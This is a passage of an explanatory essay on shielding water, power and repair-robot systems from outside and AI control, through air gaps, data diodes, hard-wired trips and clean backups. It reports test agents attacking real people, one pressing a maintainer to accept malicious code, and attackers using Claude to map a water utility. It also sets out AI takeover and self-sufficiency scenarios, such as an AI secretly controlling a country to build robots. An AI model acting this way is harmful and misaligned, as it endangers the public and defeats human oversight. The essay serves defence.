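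In August, AISI disclosed an incident of its own, which happened while it was testing seven models in 122 runs on two ranges. Agents attacked real people and organisations, and one agent pressed a software maintainer to accept malicious code. Компьютерное Обозрение counts 19 potentially dangerous actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. All the attempted attacks failed. The agents had no barrier to break through, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access and disabled some of their safety filters.

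Most of these agents were pursuing tasks their testers had set, so they were not seeking power over anyone. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, writing in POWER, argues that infrastructure operators should nevertheless treat the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as near-misses, because the attacks were side effects of pursuing another goal. His company supplies the energy industry and would benefit if the industry spent more on security, but his point is sound, because an agent that misunderstands its test can still stop a pump.

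None of these agents had to cross an air gap, because each had an internet connection and each target was online. The cyber ranges likewise started the models on the network they were attacking. There appears to be no public record of an AI getting into an air-gapped system, but this is weak evidence that air gaps work against AI, because agents with a connection had little reason to try anything harder. Many agents trying and failing to cross an air gap would be much stronger evidence, though only about the models tested.

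The incidents show how easily people can be wrong about a barrier. Irregular's test environment had an internet connection it should not have had, and AISI's router gave the Astra models access AISI had not intended. Both organisations specialise in this work. A waterworks could just as easily believe it had an air gap while a forgotten modem was still transmitting tank levels.

### People using AI against working plants

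The best-documented case of AI helping with an attack on infrastructure took place in Mexico in January 2026, when attackers used AI, mostly Anthropic's Claude, against several government organisations. The AI mapped their networks and singled out a water utility's management interface as a possible route to the utility's controls. Dragos, a company that sells security products for industrial plants, reported in May that there was no evidence the attackers had reached those controls. It found that the AI had reduced the time and expertise needed to find the target and plan an approach, but had not invented a new method of attack.

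People using AI carried out this attack and chose the victims. No public case appears to show an AI disrupting a working plant on its own. Human attackers have disrupted plants, though. Help Net Security reported in October that over the previous six months attackers had disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and had shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Nobody has publicly attributed any of these attacks to AI.

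AI may still have played a part. Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, argues in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026) that many operators collect too little data from their control systems to work out afterwards what happened, when or why. An attacker who used a model to plan the break-in might also leave the same traces as one who hired an engineer.

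Lee also describes how a group of human attackers, which Dragos calls KAMACITE, spent months on preparation, mapping the control loops of US infrastructure. A control loop is the set of sensors, controllers and machinery that together run a process. If the Booz Allen results carry over to working plants, AI could make such mapping much faster.

### AI on the protected side

Operators are meanwhile installing AI in their own plants. They have used machine learning for forecasting and data analysis for years, while people made the critical decisions. Some are now moving AI into the control loop. Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), also by Lee, describes serious discussions and some early deployments of AI agents that make decisions in battery farms, solar farms, wind farms and mines. He says pressure from boards and investors is shortening the time available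 to test these systems.

Lee's main remedy is better monitoring of industrial networks, which his company, Dragos, sells. Dragos also sells EmberAI, an AI product for industrial security staff, according to Help Net Security's *Dragos unveils OT-native AI to help critical infrastructure teams prioritize threats faster* (2026). Lee's figures therefore need some caution. He writes that industrial organisations with thorough monitoring detected and contained ransomware in an average of five days, against 42 across the industry. Organisations that pay for thorough monitoring probably differ from the rest in other ways too.

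Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, surveyed research on AI in critical infrastructure. Their paper, *SoK*, describes a similar trend, in which operators are adopting generative AI and AI agents faster than methods for checking their safety are maturing. It also discusses "shadow AI", which staff use without approval or any record. Suppose the pumping station's engineer describes a fault to a chatbot on her phone and then types its suggested fix into the PLC. An outside AI has then influenced the station's controls, even if the station has no network link.

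An AI that the town officially installs could run in the supplier's data centre or on a computer inside the station. Running it in the data centre requires a permanent connection, so the station would have no air gap. Running it inside the station can keep the air gap in place, but the model is then on the protected side. If it malfunctioned or worked against its operators, it could stop the pumps without receiving any message from outside.

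Thapa and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which operators of an electricity grid use an AI assistant that draws on manuals, maintenance records and suppliers' notices. Someone tampers with one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that looks reasonable but is unsafe. A tired operator with too many alarms to deal with accepts the recommendation and carries out the switching, so the assistant never needs permission to switch anything itself.

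Their answer is "bounded deployment", which limits what an AI system may do, what it connects to and how much damage it could cause. At the pumping station, a model might propose when to run each pump while an operator approved the schedule. The PLC would keep its own checks on pressure and temperature, which the model could not change. Lee adds that operators should remain able to run their plants without AI, partly because a supplier might go out of business overnight. The town would need the same ability if it had to disconnect from a model in the supplier's data centre or switch off one in the station.

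## How is a control system built so that nothing outside can command it?

If the town wants its pumping station to run with every outside link cut, it has to prepare long before it disconnects anything. The Australian Signals Directorate described the steps in isolation guidance it published with its partners in July 2026. The operator first decides which systems are vital, settles how much service they must deliver and to whom, groups equipment by how critical and how exposed it is, and maps every connection. It then builds the separation, and afterwards writes and tests a plan for disconnecting. An operator who starts by buying new switches will probably buy too many or put them in the wrong place.

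### Choosing the vital systems

The vital set should be as small as possible, because staff must run everything in it without outside help. In earlier guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) defined critical services as those that Australians need to survive, or that support national security and economic stability. An operator then identifies its critical customers, such as hospitals and military bases, and sets a target based on their needs, in megawatts or millions of gallons of water a day.

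How much equipment goes inside the boundary depends on the target. Suppose the station normally pumps 10 million litres a day, and the town could manage on 4 million for drinking, sanitation and the hospital. The boundary might then need to contain only one of the three pumps and the equipment that controls and powers it. The program that schedules pumping for when electricity is cheapest can stay outside.

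The directorate next wants operators to map their connections. Besides the obvious links to offices, suppliers and the internet, the map should include cloud services, connections to neighbouring utilities, and every place where vital traffic crosses a telephone company's network, a radio link or a satellite. For each connection, operators should note who owns it, what it carries and how long the service could do without it. The NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the British agency and its partners issued in January 2026, warns that an unsecured radio link inside a plant may not appear on the network diagrams. The NCSC also suggests searching the internet for the operator's own equipment, as an attacker would. That might find a forgotten modem, but somebody should still open the cabinets and trace the wires.

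### Shared equipment and hidden dependencies

Once the map is complete, the town can physically separate the station, but the station may still rely on services that nobody thinks of as part of pumping water.

| Service | What the station uses it for | What may happen after disconnection |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Checking who is logging in | Operators cannot log in |
| Name lookup | Finding the network address that belongs to a computer's name | Screens lose contact with the control server |
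| Address assignment | Lending each computer a network address for a fixed period | Computers drop off the network as the loans run out |
| Certificates | Proving that a message comes from a genuine machine | Machines reject each other's messages once a certificate expires |
| Time signals | Keeping clocks in step | Clocks drift, so logs no longer match and some login checks fail |
| Virtual machines and shared storage | Running the control server on hardware that the office also uses | The control server stops, or nobody can separate it from the office |
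| Backups and stored configurations | Reloading a PLC that has failed | Staff have no copy of its program |
| Software licences | Permission for a program to run | The program stops when it cannot renew its licence |

The directorate's list covers all of these except licences, which cause the same problem when a program has to contact its maker's server periodically. The usual remedy is to put a local copy of each service inside the vital network. A local clock that takes its time from satellites still relies on a wireless input from outside. A good free-standing clock avoids this but drifts slowly.

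These failures appear at different times. A missing login server may cause trouble within minutes, while a certificate with 60 days left causes none until day 60. An hour-long test would miss the certificate problem. Australia's target is three months of isolated running, according to iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*, and the station would fail two-thirds of the way through that period.

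The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only some can miss dependencies. Suppose the pumping station gets its name lookup from the treatment works, and the treatment works gets its time signal from the pumping station. Both keep working when the town cuts them off from the office but leaves them connected to each other, but both fail if it has to separate them. The town therefore has to decide which systems will stay connected in a crisis and test them that way.

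### Disconnection points

The town can now choose where to break the remaining links. The NCSC allows either unplugging the connection or changing the rules on a network device, provided that the device is secure and up to date. Unplugging is better for this purpose because staff can see that the plug is out, and nobody can put it back over the network.

Bringing all outside lines into one cabinet, with a label on each plug, helps the night operator find them quickly. She could also pull them in stages as a threat grows. The directorate recommends further isolation points inside the vital network, which would let staff cut off an infected treatment works before the attack reached the pumps. After any disconnection, staff should repeatedly test whether each side can reach the other, in case somebody reconnects them by mistake.

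### Grades of separation

Most systems will stay connected in some way, at least in ordinary times, and the barriers on those connections vary greatly in strength. The directorate's advice implies roughly the following order, from weakest to strongest, though it does not rank them on a single scale.

| Barrier | What enforces it | What a network attacker must do to get a command in |
|---|---|---|
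| Virtual networks and access lists | Settings on shared equipment | Change a setting, or misuse a connection that the rules allow |
| Firewall | Software on a boundary device | Exploit a flaw in the firewall, steal an administrator's login, or misuse an allowed connection |
| Encrypted tunnel over a carrier's line | Secret keys in a device at each end | Steal a key, exploit a flaw in a device, or take over one end |
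| Outward-only data diode | Hardware with no return path | Find another way in |
| No link | No path at all | Find another way in |

A virtual network, or VLAN, makes one switch behave like several. The switch labels each message with a number and delivers it only to sockets with the same number. The billing computer on network 10 cannot reach the PLC on network 20, even though both are plugged into the same switch. An access list is a set of rules that a router or switch uses to pass or drop messages based on their source, destination and the service they use.

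The directorate calls such controls "minimally effective". The separation exists only as settings, so an intruder who takes over the account that manages the switch can move the billing computer to network 20 with a short command, and a technician can do the same by accident. Some switches also copy their VLAN settings to one another automatically, and the directorate advises operators to turn this feature off. It accepts VLANs as a temporary measure while an operator builds something stronger, but its security manual rules them out for separating networks with different levels of trust. The NCSC treats access lists as the minimum between zones inside a plant, which is consistent with this advice because the plant's outer edge may need stronger protection.

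A firewall makes finer distinctions. It can track each exchange and admit a message only if it answers a request from inside. Some firewalls also read the contents of messages, so the town could let the office read the flow meter but block any instruction to change the tank's set level. But a firewall is itself a computer running software, usually in the most exposed place on the network. Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, point out that an attacker who exploits a flaw in a firewall can rewrite its rules. They add that AI is speeding up the discovery of flaws that have no fix yet.

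The NCSC wants every connection to start from inside the plant, so that the plant doesn't have to accept connections from outside. This is good practice, but it doesn't make the traffic one-way. If the station's server connects to the billing server, whoever controls the billing server can put an attack in the reply.

An encrypted tunnel does a different job from a firewall, so the order of those two rows is only approximate. The tunnel joins two trusted sites across a network that neither controls. A device at each end scrambles outgoing messages with a secret key and discards any incoming message that wasn't scrambled with the right key. An attacker inside the telephone company can cut or delay the traffic but cannot forge an order to a pump. Like other ordinary encryption, the tunnel gives weaker protection than having no cable at all.

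### How a data diode works

A data diode is a link whose hardware can carry data in one direction only. Story and den Besten built one from two media converters, small boxes that turn electrical network signals into pulses of light and back. Each box has a light source and a light detector, and two fibres normally join the boxes, one for each direction. They ran fibre only from the sender's light source to the receiver's detector, and covered the receiver's light source with electrical tape. The sender's box would not set up a connection unless its detector also received a signal, so they added a splitter that fed part of the sender's light back to that detector.

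The parts cost about $70 in spring 2025, while some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (Chan and Zhou, 2021) describes commercial designs in which manufacturers often remove the unwanted light source and detector altogether. In either version, an attacker who fully controls the receiving computer still cannot send light back. Someone in the room could peel off the tape and add a fibre, so the cabinet needs a lock.

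Ordinary network traffic fails across a diode because it depends on replies. Most of it uses TCP, a protocol in which the sender requests a connection, the receiver accepts, and the sender confirms. The receiver then acknowledges the data as it arrives, and the sender resends anything unacknowledged. A diode blocks the acceptance, so the sender gives up before transmitting any readings. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly deployed diode can harm operations in this way, which is one reason it tells operators to get expert advice first.

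Chan and Zhou explain that commercial products work around this with a stand-in program on each side of the diode. On the station's side, the program imitates the billing server. It accepts the connection, returns the acknowledgements and passes the data to the diode. On the far side, the other program opens an ordinary connection to the real billing server and delivers the data. The station's server then works as usual, but an acknowledgement only confirms that the stand-in has received the reading. If the reading is lost in the diode, the station's server is not notified.

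Software for diodes therefore has to prevent losses or make up for them, usually by sending data more than once or adding extra data from which the receiver can rebuild what is missing. If a station sends 10,000 packets a day and one in 1,000 goes missing, it loses 10 a day on average. If it sends every packet twice and the losses are independent, the chance of losing both copies is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, and the station loses a packet about once in 100 days. But Story and den Besten found that losses often come in clusters, so two copies sent close together may both disappear. Almost all the losses in their tests happened because the receiving program was too slow to handle the incoming data. With netcat, a common program with no protection against loss, 93.89 per cent of transfers succeeded. Story and den Besten found reliable settings for two other free programs and wrote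 one of their own.

At a waterworks, the diode should point outwards. Tank levels and pump readings can then reach the billing office, the engineers and the regulator, but none of their computers can send anything back, even if an attacker controls them all. Armed forces often point diodes the other way, so that information can enter a secret network but cannot leak out. At a waterworks that would be harmful, because malicious code could come in through the diode and act without sending a reply.

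Operators who want data to flow both ways sometimes install two diodes side by side, one for each direction. The NCSC calls this an "anti-pattern", a common design that people should avoid, when software on the trusted side has to process untrusted messages and manage the exchange. A flaw in that software can let an attacker in. A diode also gives no protection if an ordinary two-way cable connects the same computers. The two computers in Story and den Besten's laboratory had such a connection, which they used to automate their tests. It was harmless there, but in a plant it would leave the station open to attack.

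The NCSC also sees a use for outward diodes in a crisis, when an operator can unplug every other connection and leave the diode running so that people outside can still monitor the site. If they spot a fault, they have to tell someone there. Chan and Zhou likewise assume that people relay any instructions based on the outgoing data. An AI that had taken over the engineers' computers could not command the pumps, but it could show the engineers a false analysis that led them to phone the station with bad advice.

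### Controls that software cannot override

Some safety devices limit the damage even if a harmful command reaches the controls, whether it comes from an intruder or from an AI the town itself installed. They work because of how they were built or wired, which no message can change.

A mechanical relief valve is the simplest control that takes no outside commands. A spring holds a disc against an opening in the pipe, and water pressure pushes the disc the other way. The valve opens when the pressure times the area of the disc exceeds the force of the spring. With a spring force of 2,000 newtons and a disc of 20 square centimetres, it opens at 1 million pascals, about 10 times atmospheric pressure. Even if an attacker runs every pump at full speed and shows the operator a normal reading, the valve will still open unless somebody goes to the pipe to stop it.

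A hard-wired trip protects the pump in a similar way. The heavy switch that feeds the motor stays closed only while a small current flows through its coil. The builder can run that current through the PLC's output and then through a pressure switch on the inlet pipe. If the inlet pressure falls too low, the pressure switch opens, the current stops and so does the pump. The PLC can still stop the motor, but it cannot run it while the pressure switch is open. This protects the pump even if an intruder deletes the PLC's own pressure check.

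A local switch works on the same principle. When an operator at the cabinet turns it to "local", it disconnects the PLC's output and hands control to the buttons on the cabinet door. In one Booz Allen run, this setting stopped the AI models from starting a motor. This protection depends on the wiring. On some equipment, the switch only signals a program to allow local control, and anyone who can alter the program can make it ignore that signal. Many modern trips also contain small programmable computers. Before relying on such a device, an engineer needs to check how it would behave if its software were malicious.

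These devices protect pipes, motors and people better than they protect the water supply. A pump that trips safely still stops pumping, so an attacker who wants to cut off a town's water may still succeed. Someone has to be able to start the pump by hand and watch the tank. The NCSC asks operators whether they could continue manually if they lost their connections, and whether they have a clear, tested procedure for doing so.

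### Triton, 2017

Large plants often rely on safety controllers, which are also computers, to monitor a process and shut it down if conditions become dangerous. A safety controller resembles a PLC but has spare processors, checks itself for faults and should fail predictably. It normally works separately from the controllers that run the process, so that a fault in one does not disable the other.

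In 2017, attackers put malicious code on the safety controllers of a refinery. Hart Energy reports that the British government placed the refinery in Saudi Arabia, and that earlier accounts had identified it as the Petro Rabigh complex. ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), an analysis by the US government's industrial cyber-security team, found that the code, usually called Triton, could change a controller's working memory and run further instructions on demand. The code alone would not have caused an accident, because the safety controllers did not run the process. The danger would have come from disabling them while sabotaging the process.

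Instead, Triton caused a fault, and the safety systems made two automatic emergency shutdowns of the plant between May and September, according to a US indictment summarised in the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*. Prosecutors charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute, and would have to prove their allegations in court. However, *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* (Miller, Brubaker and colleagues, 2019) reports that investigators at the security company FireEye also concluded that the attackers had caused a shutdown by accident. The investigators had by then found the same attackers inside a second facility.

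Two simple barriers were missing at the refinery. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* reports that the safety controller was connected to the operations network, contrary to standard practice, and that its key switch was set to "program". The switch is a physical lock on the front of the controller, and according to ICS-CERT nobody can reprogram the controller while the key is set to "run" or "remote". Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric* quotes an engineer at the manufacturer who also said that the attackers needed both access to the safety network and the key in the program position.

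ICS-CERT found that once Triton was in the controller's memory, attackers on the safety network could use it whatever the position of the key. The key only keeps new code out, whereas a separate network also stops anyone from sending commands to code that is already there. ICS-CERT recommended both, but acknowledged that some plants cannot disconnect their safety controllers completely because they need live data from them. An outward diode would suit many of those plants. Any plant with safety controllers also has good reason to keep some spring-loaded relief valves, because they have no memory to infect.

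### A dispersed electricity network

The pumping station is small enough to isolate with a few plugs. An electricity transmission company is harder to isolate, and the Australian Signals Directorate uses a fictitious one to illustrate its plan for disconnecting in stages. The company has substation controls and safety systems, a central system that manages the flow of energy, and connections to neighbouring grids and to an independent system operator, which coordinates the wider grid.

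Suppose a power utility has 80 substations spread over 500 kilometres. In the layout Chan and Zhou describe, the devices in each substation report to a local computer, which connects to the control centre over lines leased from a telephone company. Many of the devices are decades old, carry out commands without checking who sent them, and lack the computing power for modern encryption.

Cutting off every substation separately would stop remote commands, and local protection would still disconnect a line struck by lightning. But operators in the control centre could no longer see how heavily each line was loaded or reroute power when a line failed. Crews at all 80 sites would have to coordinate both tasks by telephone, while lines might overload within minutes. Water utilities have a milder version of the same problem, and WaterISAC considers complete physical isolation at every site infeasible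 for many of them.

If the company owns cables along its whole route, it can reserve a pair of fibres for vital traffic, or a separate wavelength of light within a fibre. The 80 substations and the control centre then form one isolated system. If it has to lease lines, the directorate allows strong encryption as the fallback, on the assumption that the telephone company's network may be hostile. The company should put a dedicated encryption device at each end rather than rely on encryption built into the control equipment. Each device should accept only traffic that belongs to the encrypted tunnel, and only staff inside the vital network should be able to change its settings. Services that telephone companies sell as private networks are not enough by themselves, since many only label the traffic and do not encrypt it.

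Even if the line is encrypted, an attacker who controls the telephone company's equipment can cut off all 80 substations at once, so the directorate tells operators to consider an emergency plan for keeping them connected. Local protection and hard-wired trips also have to keep each substation safe when it loses contact.

The tunnel also carries forged commands if the attacker is already inside a substation. Chan and Zhou propose adding a small computer to each substation's local network to monitor every command. The control centre sends this computer a copy of each genuine command over a secure channel. If a command appears on the local network without a matching copy, the computer treats it as false and tries to cancel its effect. The old devices need no changes. An intruder physically in the substation could still attach equipment to the wires or attack the monitoring computer, but would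 find it harder to stay hidden.

Some connections may have to stay open even in a crisis, because cutting them would endanger people or stop the service. For those, the Australian Signals Directorate asks for a hardened boundary, the ability to rebuild vital systems quickly and, where appropriate, a cross domain solution. Its *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2025) describes such a solution as an assured system that controls what passes between networks with different levels of trust. Unlike a diode, it also examines the content. The NCSC expects hardware to check at least the structure of anything from an untrusted network before software on the trusted side handles it.

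The transmission company could use a diode to send its readings to the system operator. Instructions coming back would need a cross domain solution, or a person on the telephone. The cross domain solution's hardware might accept only a substation number from 1 to 80 and a power level from 0 to 500 megawatts, so a message could not carry malicious code. It would still pass a forged instruction to set substation 12 to 0, because the message is valid. To guard against this, the company would need a limit at the substation on how far and how fast the power can change, or an operator who calls back to check the instruction before acting on it.

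## Why isolate the systems that carry out repairs?

A substation that accepts no outside commands still wears out, and storms and attackers can damage it. Its repair system is everything that gets it working again, including crews, robots, tools, software and backups. One reason to keep that system off the network is that a rogue AI would need working power stations, data centres and chips, so it would depend on people for as long as people do the repairs. The other is that people rebuilding after an attack need tools and software that the attacker could not have reached.

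### An AI that needs no people

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026), a researcher at the AI-testing organisation METR, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. Just to stay switched on, the AIs would need robots to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house their chips. To keep growing, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centres and power stations.

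An AI might know how to do all this and still not be self-sufficient. Cotra describes a world where people still build and maintain the power stations by hand. If all the people died, the AIs might not be able to build robots fast enough to save the grid, although she allows that the AIs might find a creative solution. People could therefore keep an AI dependent on them by choosing who or what does the repairs. Cotra doubts that they will. She expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to race to automate their own work, and is sceptical that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years once the technology was ready.

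In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics, debate when AI might become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years of January 2026, and possible within five. Lee puts the chance at under 10 per cent within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

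Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots' bodies. Cotra believes today's humanoid robots are of little use mostly because the AI controlling them isn't good enough, so better AI could make existing designs useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Human hands have many touch sensors and can apply just the right force. A human body can also work for decades, while a prototype robot might run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. Lee saw small delivery robots working well on a university campus six years earlier and expected them to be everywhere soon, but they still aren't.

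Lee also doubts that an AI would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because much of what the workers know is not written down. Cotra replies that companies have a financial incentive to train AI on that knowledge, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Both forecasts are personal judgements, and they differ too much for anyone to plan on either date.

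An AI could become much less dependent on people long before it could do without them. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI might be able to coerce or recruit all of them. Lee thinks the number will stay far higher for a long time, because the remaining jobs are scattered. Someone has to be at a mine in Chile when a machine jams, and someone has to climb a telephone pole. Repairing power lines is also scattered work, and a fleet of networked line robots would do it instead of people.

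### Would killing everyone doom the AI?

AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone in a world like today's would probably doom itself, because people run the power stations and make the replacement parts. The processors in data centres last about five to seven years, and making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Individual engineers hold much of the knowledge involved.

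An AI might work out how to do all this itself, but it would have to test its skills before relying on them. AI Impacts thinks people could notice an AI making chips or running its own grid much more easily than they could find out whether it was lying about its aims. An AI could force or persuade people with the right skills to work for it, but it would need all of them, and they are spread around the world. The argument assumes that the AI has long-term goals, since only then would it need to survive. One reader objects that the essay never tries to solve these problems from the AI's side, and so overlooks obvious ways for an AI to reduce them.

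Turchin takes a similar view in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*. He argues that an AI can rule without people only if it has robots that work without them. Without robots, it could still kill everyone and itself, or rule by enslaving people. An AI that built ordinary robots in large numbers would risk being discovered and attacked before it finished. In his scenario, the AI secretly takes over one country through human puppets and spends about a year building robots there. The main difficulty is chip factories. It then attacks the rest of the world.

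Turchin mentions that an AI could skip the visible construction stage if every household already owned a robot. The AI would then only have to take control of machines that people had built for themselves. Networked repair robots would suit it better than household ones, because they already have the tools and strength to maintain a grid.

An AI might also manage without the supply chain for a while by scavenging. Suppose everyone has died, and one AI as able as a brilliant engineer is running on a single chip, powered by a solar panel instead of the grid, and controls two robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from empty houses and data centres, and each working set runs another copy of the AI. Solar panels can last for decades, and chips might outlast their usual lifespan if the AI kept them cool and clean. That could give it as long as it needed to relearn how to make new chips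 and panels.

Whether this works depends on how long the robots last. Suppose each robot works for 300 days before it wears out and needs 400 days to build another from scrap. Each robot then builds three-quarters of a replacement on average, and the population dies out. If a replacement takes 100 days, each robot builds three, and the population grows. Lee's doubts about hands and reliability apply here too. The scenario also assumes that the AI fits on one chip, whereas today's largest models run across many linked processors. But an AI that began with a thousand captured repair robots could tolerate far more failures than one that began with two.

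Even if the AI needs people, that may only delay it. RAND has studied what an AI would need to cause human extinction, and according to The Sociable, its list includes surviving and operating without human maintainers. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that an AI in control would not need to hurry, since people who had lost control would probably never regain it. The AI could keep them working until it had enough robots.

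A rogue AI's dependence on people for repairs is useful only while those people are free to stop work. Isolating repair robots helps preserve that freedom, because an AI that cannot command the robots still needs the people who control them. But isolation would do nothing against the other route Cotra considers possible, in which a superintelligence skips ordinary robots and develops tiny self-copying machines.

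### Rebuilding from clean copies

The second reason for isolating repair systems, which also applies to human attackers, is that operators may need to rebuild a system even after disconnecting it. In its October 2025 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate asks operators to be able to rebuild their vital systems completely as well as isolate them. An attacker may do the damage before the system is disconnected, or leave behind code that acts afterwards. The isolation may also be incomplete, or the operator may not be confident of having removed the intruder. Ordinary backups may be missing or untrustworthy.

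The directorate wants operators to keep offline, tested copies of firmware (the software built into a device), configurations and processes. Operators should also work out the minimum they need to restore a critical function, and store spare equipment where staff can reach it quickly.

Suppose an intruder has altered the program in one of the town's PLCs. An engineer installs a spare PLC and uses a laptop to load a saved copy of the program. This works only if the spare, the laptop and the copy are all clean. If she also reads her email on the laptop, the intruder may already have compromised it. The town could keep a second laptop for repairs in a locked cupboard, never connect it to the internet, and install a version of the PLC maker's software that doesn't need to renew its licence online.

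The age of the copies also matters. If the town saves its PLC programs once a month and keeps the last six copies, a change that an intruder made eight months ago will be in all six. The town needs at least one much older copy and a record of every legitimate change since. It can also print a fingerprint of each file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching fingerprint shows that the file hasn't changed since the fingerprint was printed, but the file could already have been malicious then.

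Operators usually choose the number of spares with ordinary faults in mind. Two spare PLCs may be plenty for a station with 12, because several rarely fail in the same week, but an attacker can ruin all 12 in one evening. Other towns may need replacements from the same supplier at the same time, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that operators will compete for suppliers, specialists, fuel and chemicals in a crisis.

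OT Security Notes' *Recovery Procedures* (2026) divides recovery into five phases: assessing the damage, planning, rebuilding, checking that everything works, and restoring operations. It warns that pressure to resume production can lead staff to restart equipment that is still compromised, and tells them to verify the safety systems first. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher similarly warns that people who lift emergency measures before removing a rogue AI are back where they started. He proposes bringing computers back in a "safe mode" for diagnosis, and suggests that data centres might need one designed for loss of control. Replacing the network equipment and computers would give nearly complete confidence, but he doubts that anyone would pay for it unless the damage was already close to existential.

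### When the repair tools need the broken system

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. The company, now called Meta, said that a command sent during routine maintenance had disconnected its data centres from one another. A checking tool should have blocked the command, but it had a bug. The company's name-lookup servers could no longer reach the data centres, so they stopped announcing their location to the rest of the internet.

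Engineers could not log in remotely to fix the fault because the network they needed was down. The loss of name lookup also broke many of their internal tools. The company had to send people to the data centres, where physical security slowed them down. The equipment was also designed to be hard to alter, even with physical access.

The tools failed because they depended on the network they were meant to repair. No attacker was involved, and nobody had tampered with the tools. The Australian Signals Directorate advises operators to manage network equipment over dedicated connections, separate from ordinary traffic, wherever they can. Such a connection gives access to all the equipment managed through it, so the directorate also tells operators to block remote access to it from less trusted networks. It advises them to keep a paper copy of their isolation plans and set up emergency communications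 in advance.

An electricity grid has the same problem on a larger scale. Most large power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. After a total blackout, engineers restore the grid with a procedure called a black start. They begin with a station that can start on its own, such as a hydroelectric plant with a diesel generator to open its gates, and use its output to power a line to a larger station, which can then start.

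Crews then have to reconnect customers a few at a time. If the running stations can supply another 20 megawatts and an operator connects a district that draws 40, the generators slow down and protective devices may disconnect them, in which case the crews would have to begin again. A district may also draw more than usual at first, because refrigerators and heaters that have been off for hours all start together. Operators in the control room therefore have to know what each station can supply and tell crews at the substations when to close each breaker.

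The systems that carry out repairs have to work without the grid. Substations use batteries to operate their breakers, and many batteries last only for hours. Mobile-phone masts lose power too, so crews need radios or telephone lines with their own supply. They also need printed switching instructions in case the server that stores them has no power. An attacker who could send a substation one false instruction during the restart might undo a day's work, so the communications need protection as well as power.

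Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper on hijacked robots, that trained repairers could also be scarce after an attack if robots had taken over much of the work. The operators would then need robots to make repairs just when they had most reason to distrust them.

### A robot that repairs power lines

A hypothetical electricity company uses 40 robots to climb pylons and replace cracked insulators, the parts that hold a live wire away from the metal. Staff in a control centre send each robot its jobs over the mobile network, and the manufacturer sends software updates the same way. Each robot also downloads maps of the lines and uploads diagnostic files about its own condition. An operator at the foot of the pylon watches the work and can take over with a handheld control.

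An attacker who got into the control centre could order all 40 robots to cut wires instead of mending them. Vermeer and colleagues warn that a single software update could put a fleet like this under an adversary's control. The company can remove the channels that carry orders and updates one by one, at a growing cost.

| Channel removed | What the company loses | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
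| Remote tasking | A few people in one room can no longer direct the whole fleet | A malicious update changes how the robot carries out a proper job |
| Updates over the air | Repairs to faulty software arrive later, and someone has to bring them | A false map sends the robot to a live wire |
| Map and diagnostic files | Operators must find each fault themselves, and the manufacturer cannot spot wear from afar | An implant is already inside, or someone misleads the operator |
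| On-site operator | Nobody can correct the robot or stop it | Any fault or implant runs unchecked |

Without remote tasking, the company needs an operator beside every working robot. This may add little cost if the safety rules already require an operator there. Otherwise, the company may have to replace three controllers in an office with 40 operators in vans, and it loses much of the saving that led it to buy robots.

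Vermeer and colleagues suggest letting robots take updates only while they are at rest and wired to an authorised charging station. This prevents an update from interrupting a job and makes it harder for an outsider to insert malicious code. But if the charging station is on the internet, an attacker can put the code there and wait for the robots to connect. Isolating the robots therefore requires keeping the station offline too and having an engineer carry the updates in, though those updates can also be malicious.

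Even though maps contain no instructions, a wrong entry can kill the operator or black out a district if the robot relies on the map to identify which wires are switched off. The company can have the operator test each wire with a separate instrument before the robot touches it. The diagnostic files are easier to handle because they only need to travel outwards. The depot could send them to the manufacturer through a data diode.

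The last channel, the operator, should stay, because an isolated robot is more dangerous with nobody beside it. She should have a hard-wired stop button. The company can also limit what the robot can physically do. Vermeer and colleagues recommend giving robots only the abilities their work requires, including limits on speed, reach and force. If an insulator robot's arm cannot cut a wire, a hijacker cannot make it cut one. Lee's general-purpose humanoid, which has good hands, would be far more useful to a hijacker.

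Vermeer and colleagues would keep some wireless links. They propose encrypted channels for authorised human controllers, as well as receivers that can trigger a safe shutdown of a robot. A rogue AI could still exploit such a receiver, but the harm depends on what the receiver controls. If it connects only to the stop circuit, a forged signal can halt the repairs but cannot direct the robot's arm.

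### Robots that stop without permission

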